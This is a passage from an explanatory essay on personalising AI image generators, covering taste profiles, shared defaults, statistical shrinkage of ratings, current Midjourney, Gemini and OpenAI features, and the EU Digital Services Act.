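People's tastes change for other reasons too, as Hume's reader moves from Ovid to Horace to Tacitus, and a profile can lag behind. If Maria has made 100 choices that favour woodcuts and then comes to prefer watercolours, her next 20 choices make up only 17% of a profile that weights all choices equally. Giving each new choice 5% of the total weight, and scaling down the earlier ones to make room, would raise that share to 64%. But the profile would then be about as noisy as one based on 39 equally weighted choices instead of 120, so a passing mood would affect it more.

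Maerten and colleagues summarise a new user's taste with a formula that weights pictures by rating, not by date. Among Civitai users, the method that best predicted people's next LoRA used the order of their past choices. This result is consistent with changing tastes, but also with people working on one project at a time.

A profile can't register a new taste if its user never sees pictures of that kind. Under full personalisation, Maria would see a watercolour only if she asked for one. With the 75% mix, there is an 82% chance that at least one of her next 20 pictures will be a watercolour. How much of its output a service should reserve for such exploration depends partly on whether people want it.

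The evidence that people like variety is indirect. Holtz and colleagues cite an observational study of Spotify in which people with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. People who broadened their listening did so by relying less on the algorithm. The study doesn't show that variety kept people on Spotify, since keen listeners may both explore more and stay longer. On MovieLens, people who took recommendations narrowed less and rated their films more highly, but they had chosen to follow the recommendations, so they may have differed from other users to begin with.

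Whether someone wants to be surprised probably depends on the task as much as on the person. Someone illustrating a children's book may need 30 pictures in one style, but may want 30 different styles when searching for ideas. A system can't distinguish these situations using a profile that records only which pictures the person liked.

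## How should a shared default and personal taste be combined?

A service that learns its users' tastes needs rules for when to act on what it has learned. When the things that could shape a picture conflict, a developer could settle the conflict in this order:

1. limits that protect other people
2. the user's explicit request
3. the user's personal profile
4. the shared default

Limits come first because a user can't consent to harm on someone else's behalf. The request outranks the profile because a profile is only a guess at what the user would ask for. The profile outranks the shared default because it is a guess about this user rather than about everyone. The default applies to whatever the other three leave open.

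### When a request contradicts a profile

Suppose a user whose profile strongly favours polish asks for an ugly, badly lit photograph of a wedding cake for a satirical poster. Under this order, the user should get the ugly photograph. A service that adds up scores might not deliver it. If an ugly picture scores 0.9 for fitting the request and 0.1 for fitting the profile, while a polished one scores 0.4 and 0.9, the totals are 1.0 and 1.3, and the service would choose the polished picture.

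An ordered rule would first discard every picture that scores below, say, 0.8 for fitting the request, then use the user's taste profile to choose among the rest. Always taking the best fit would be too strict, because a picture scoring 0.91 would beat one scoring 0.90 even if the user much preferred the second.

The profile can still guide qualities that the request doesn't specify, such as the shape of the picture. But many learned profiles mix all of a person's preferences into one list of numbers, so the service may have to switch the whole profile off for this request. It should also not treat the poster as evidence that the user now likes ugly pictures.

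The shared default must also be adjustable. Guo and colleagues want users to be able to turn down a model's tuning towards popular taste or switch it off. They show selected pictures from a LoRA that helps Flux Dev follow requests for unattractive images.

### How wide should the limits be?

A developer can undermine this ordering by treating matters of taste as limits. Guo and colleagues distinguish content that harms, targets or endangers people from content that merely departs from norms of beauty, optimism or order. They argue that developers confuse the two, and that suppressing decay, horror or grotesque bodies protects a company's reputation more than its users.

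Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) ban gore and discourage "visually shocking or disturbing content", which could rule out some satire and horror. One reason beyond reputation is that pictures are public by default and users can be as young as 13, so a gory picture may reach people who didn't ask for it. This reason is weaker for pictures made in the paid stealth mode, which Midjourney tries not to publish, but the terms make no exception for them.

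Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) proposed a general structure for such limits in *Personalisation within Bounds*. They wrote about language models, but the structure also applies to image models. Governments set restrictions that nobody can waive, providers add their own restrictions and requirements, and users can adapt the model within both. This lets people benefit from personalisation without giving them access to dangerous content through their profiles.

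The provider's own rules are the weak point in matters of taste, because the provider could write its house style into them. Requiring it to name the people each rule protects could reduce this risk, but wouldn't settle every case, because people disagree about which pictures are harmful.

### Two people on one account

Suppose Maria and Tom share an account. If she rates woodcuts 9 and glossy pictures 3, and he does the reverse, their merged profile gives both styles an average of 6. The average obscures both preferences, just as a single score for all users would.

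Separate profiles solve this if the service can identify who is typing. If it has to guess, a wrong guess may be worse than no personalisation. If the right profile gives a user a picture worth 0.9, the wrong one gives 0.2, and the shared default gives both people 0.6, guessing is better than the default only when the service is right more than 57% of the time.

The order of precedence doesn't help when Maria and Tom want one picture for their kitchen wall. Suppose they rate three options out of 10:

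| Option | Maria | Tom | Total | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodcut | 10 | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Muted photograph | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Glossy picture | 2 | 9 | 11 | 2 |

The woodcut has the highest total, but the photograph is best for whichever person is less satisfied. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested what language models do when these two rules disagree. It gave three models two users' ratings of five options in 1,200 such cases, half with invented ratings and half with real film ratings.

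When nobody had said who should decide how to combine the ratings, the models picked an option themselves in 93% to 98% of cases. When users had asked to be consulted first if reasonable approaches disagreed, the models picked an option in fewer than 0.1% of cases, and almost always explained the alternatives and asked. When users left the decision to the model, it always picked an option, but different models favoured different rules. Every model applied either rule perfectly when told which to use.

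An image service could therefore ask Maria and Tom once how to settle their disagreements and save the answer. It could also show each of them both pictures, which costs little more than making one.

### How far to trust a profile

A new profile rests on few ratings, and some of those will reflect a passing mood. The standard statistical remedy is to mix the user's own average with the population's:

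estimate = (*n* × personal mean + *k* × population mean) / (*n* + *k*).

Here *n* is the number of ratings the user has given, and *k* is the variance of the noise in a single rating divided by the variance in true liking between people. When *n* equals *k*, the two means get equal weight.

Suppose people rate woodcuts 6 out of 10 on average, Maria's ratings of them average 9, and *k* is 4. After one rating, the estimate is (1 × 9 + 4 × 6) / 5 = 6.6. After five ratings it is 7.7, and after twenty it is 8.5.

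The right *k* depends on what the service is estimating. In the laboratory ratings of abstract paintings, noise varied about half as much as private taste, which gives a *k* of about 0.5 for estimating how much one person likes one painting. The *k* for a whole style would be larger, because the same person likes some woodcuts more than others.

If liking and noise both follow bell curves, no other estimate has a smaller average squared error. Most people whose first rating is 9 don't like woodcuts that much. They happened to see a good one or were in a generous mood, and the true liking of everyone who starts with a 9 averages 6.6.

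Maria is different because her true liking is 9. To see how inaccurate the formula is for her, suppose true liking has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, which gives the same *k* of 4. The table shows the average squared error after five ratings.

| Estimate | All users | Someone whose true liking is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Population mean only | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Personal mean only | 0.8 | 0.8 |
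| Formula | 0.44 | 2.0 |

The formula nearly halves the average error, but its error for Maria is two and a half times what her own ratings alone would give. For a given number of ratings, it closes the same fraction of the gap between the population mean and each person's true liking, so people further from the mean need more ratings before their estimates are accurate. Someone whose true liking is 7 needs four ratings, on average, before the estimate comes within half a point, while Maria needs twenty. After five ratings, about 9% of users would get better estimates from their own ratings alone.

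Methods that use a penalty to keep each user's weights close to shared ones, such as Bai and colleagues' PAT, have a similar effect. The drawback is hard to notice because average accuracy improves.

A developer can reduce it by learning how tastes are distributed, not just their mean and variance. Suppose liking for woodcuts is 9 among 10% of people and about 5.7 among the other 90%. The mean is still 6 and *k* is still 4. But after five ratings averaging 9, a service that modeled these two groups would put the probability that Maria belonged to the smaller one at 99%, and would estimate her liking at almost exactly 9 instead of 7.7. This works only if the developer has found the group, which requires ratings from enough of its members.

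### Why a default matters when people can change it

The default probably matters even if users can switch it off or ask for something else, because research on other choices suggests that many won't. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and to say whether they would be organ donors. The share who ended up as donors was 42% when people had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose with no default. The opt-in default therefore seems to have kept many people from an option they would have chosen if asked directly.

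Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which would raise an option's share from 50% to about 75%, assuming a bell curve. The effect varied widely and was larger when people saw the default as a recommendation or as something they already had.

These studies don't cover image generators, where the effect could be stronger or weaker. Users see the default look immediately and can try again within seconds, which should make them more likely to change it. But unlike a donor form, which states the alternative, an image service seldom shows which other looks it can make, and this could make users more likely to keep the default.

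The effect also applies to personalisation itself. Far more people will probably have personal profiles if the service turns them on automatically than if users have to find a setting. Requiring people to choose, as the neutral form did, avoids both defaults but adds a step for everyone.

### What a shared default is good for

A shared default lets people predict what a prompt will produce, which matters to anyone making a series of matching pictures. A model update can break that predictability. When Midjourney made version 8.1 its standard model, it told users that the look remained consistent with version 7. But it also warns customers in its terms that the art style may change and that they should not depend on any attribute of the pictures.

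Shared defaults also make evaluation easier. Researchers who compare two generators, or check how one portrays surgeons, need to know that their results come from the model and not from the tester's profile. With personalisation on, an auditor would have to test many profiles and could miss a fault that affects only some of them.

People also learn from one another's results. With ChatGPT Images 2.5, users can share a picture along with its prompt so that others can adapt it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). If a hidden profile had shaped the original, the prompt alone wouldn't reproduce its look. Midjourney's *Personalization* describes a short code for the profile that can be added to the prompt, so that anyone who has the code can use the same profile.

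Finally, a shared default needs no personal data and works from a person's first prompt. None of these benefits depends on the default's look. A muted default would be as predictable as a glossy one, so the benefits justify having a default but not tuning it to the majority's favourite.

### What current products do

Midjourney asks users to choose between pairs of pictures and builds a profile from their choices. A setting from 0 to 1,000, normally at 100, controls how strongly the profile affects a picture. Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards* later introduced several named profiles per user, who can set any number of them as the default. A profile needs 40 ratings to start and should be "fairly stable" by 200, although 2,000 still improve it. With a *k* of 4, 40 ratings would give a user's own choices 91% of the weight, but a profile has to cover many qualities of a picture at once.

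In 2025, Midjourney's version 7 became its first model with personalisation on by default. Midjourney's *V7 Alpha* says that users must spend about five minutes unlocking it and can turn it off at any time. Midjourney's *Version 8.2* promises a much better grasp of personal taste, especially for people who have "a ton of ratings".

Users can also skip the ratings and upload pictures they like. According to Midjourney's *Moodboards*, they can make several collections, each with its own style, and apply one or more to every prompt. They can turn personalisation on or off with a button next to the prompt box. Midjourney gives no figures on how often users prefer the personalised pictures.

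Google's *New ways to create personalized images in the Gemini app*, from April 2026, describes a feature that fills in short prompts such as "Design my dream house" with tastes and lifestyle details from the user's other Google apps. Sharon (2026), in *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users*, lists Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search among the sources and announces that the feature is available free to all eligible users in the United States. The connection to these apps is off unless the user opts in, according to Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*.

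This saves people from rating pictures, but emails and searches are better evidence of how someone lives than of which pictures they like. A person who books skiing holidays may still prefer a picture of a house in a city. Google's feature changes a picture's content as well as its look. A "Sources" button shows which photograph the system used, and users can replace it or tell Gemini what it got wrong.

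Users of OpenAI's Images 2.5 can control the result with sketches, templates and comments placed on the picture, so their request guides the result. OpenAI's announcement of the model describes no taste profile. ChatGPT does have a general memory that users can correct or turn off, and it sometimes lists the sources behind a personalised reply, though OpenAI cautions that the list may be incomplete.

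### Does European law require an off switch?

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act comes close to requiring a shared default. Very large online platforms and search engines must offer, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that isn't based on profiling. A service is "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the European Commission has formally designated it as such. The Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to predict someone's preferences, so a taste profile would count.

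Article 38 probably doesn't cover image generation. The Act defines a recommender system as one that a platform uses to suggest information to its users or to decide its order and prominence. A generator that makes a new picture for one user doesn't obviously do either. If a very large platform ran a gallery of its users' pictures, the article would cover a personalised feed in that gallery, but not the profile used to generate the pictures.

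Even where it applies, Article 38 doesn't require the unprofiled option to be the default, so research on defaults suggests that few people would select it. Extending the rule to generators would protect users who object to profiling but do little for minority tastes, because users who chose the unprofiled option would usually get the shared default.

### Measures a developer could take

A visible switch for turning off personalisation takes the least work, though the developer has to keep testing the service in both modes. But it returns a dissatisfied user to the majority's look. Guo and colleagues propose a second switch, for turning off the tuning, which would do more for minority tastes. However, the same tuning also trained the model to avoid extra fingers, so a user who switched it off might get malformed hands along with grain. Developers would first have to train soundness and taste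 separately.

Several profiles per person would help the satirist keep work separate from personal taste, and would help two people who share an account. But each profile would learn from fewer choices. With a *k* of 4, the user's own average gets 71% of the weight if ten ratings go into one profile, but only 56% in each profile if they are split evenly between two. Profiles can also go out of date. Niji Journey, Midjourney's anime-focused sister service, told users in 2025 that each profile works with only one model, although Midjourney's *Using the Website* says that a user's main version 7 profile is compatible with version 8.2. Many people won't bother to manage profiles, so the service still needs a sensible default for them.

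A service can also reserve some pictures for exploration, by giving them a look it wouldn't have chosen based on the user's profile. This limits the narrowing that personalisation can cause and gives the service a chance to discover new tastes, but it reduces immediate satisfaction. If one picture in ten is exploratory, and the user's satisfaction averages 0.9 for a favoured look and 0.4 for an exploratory one, average satisfaction falls from 0.90 to 0.85.

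Users who pay for each picture could fairly object to funding experiments they didn't ask for. The service could partly address this objection by labelling exploratory pictures, adding them as free extras, and leaving them out when someone is working on a series. It should also explore only where the request leaves the look open, or exploration would override the request, as a badly used profile does.

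Finally, developers should report satisfaction for the worst-served tenth of users as well as the mean for all users, which can rise even when the worst-served become less satisfied. The figure for the worst-served tenth is easy to underestimate. If every user were equally satisfied at 0.70, noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 in each user's measured satisfaction would make the lowest tenth appear to average 0.52. To avoid this error, developers should use half of each user's ratings to find the worst-served tenth and the other half to measure their satisfaction, which would give about 0.70 in this example.

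This requires a larger study, because a panel of 1,000 people contains only 100 in the worst-served tenth, and each of them has to rate enough pictures to divide into separate sets. The panel must also include people who have stopped using the service, or the figure will improve whenever the unhappiest users leave.

A more basic objection is that some people give low ratings to everything, and no generator could please them. To account for this, a developer could also show each person pictures in several other styles and record how much more they like the best of these than the service's usual output. The difference would be small for people who rate everything harshly and large for people whose tastes are unserved. The developer could also use it to check whether profiles that start near the population mean adapt too slowly for the people furthest from it.
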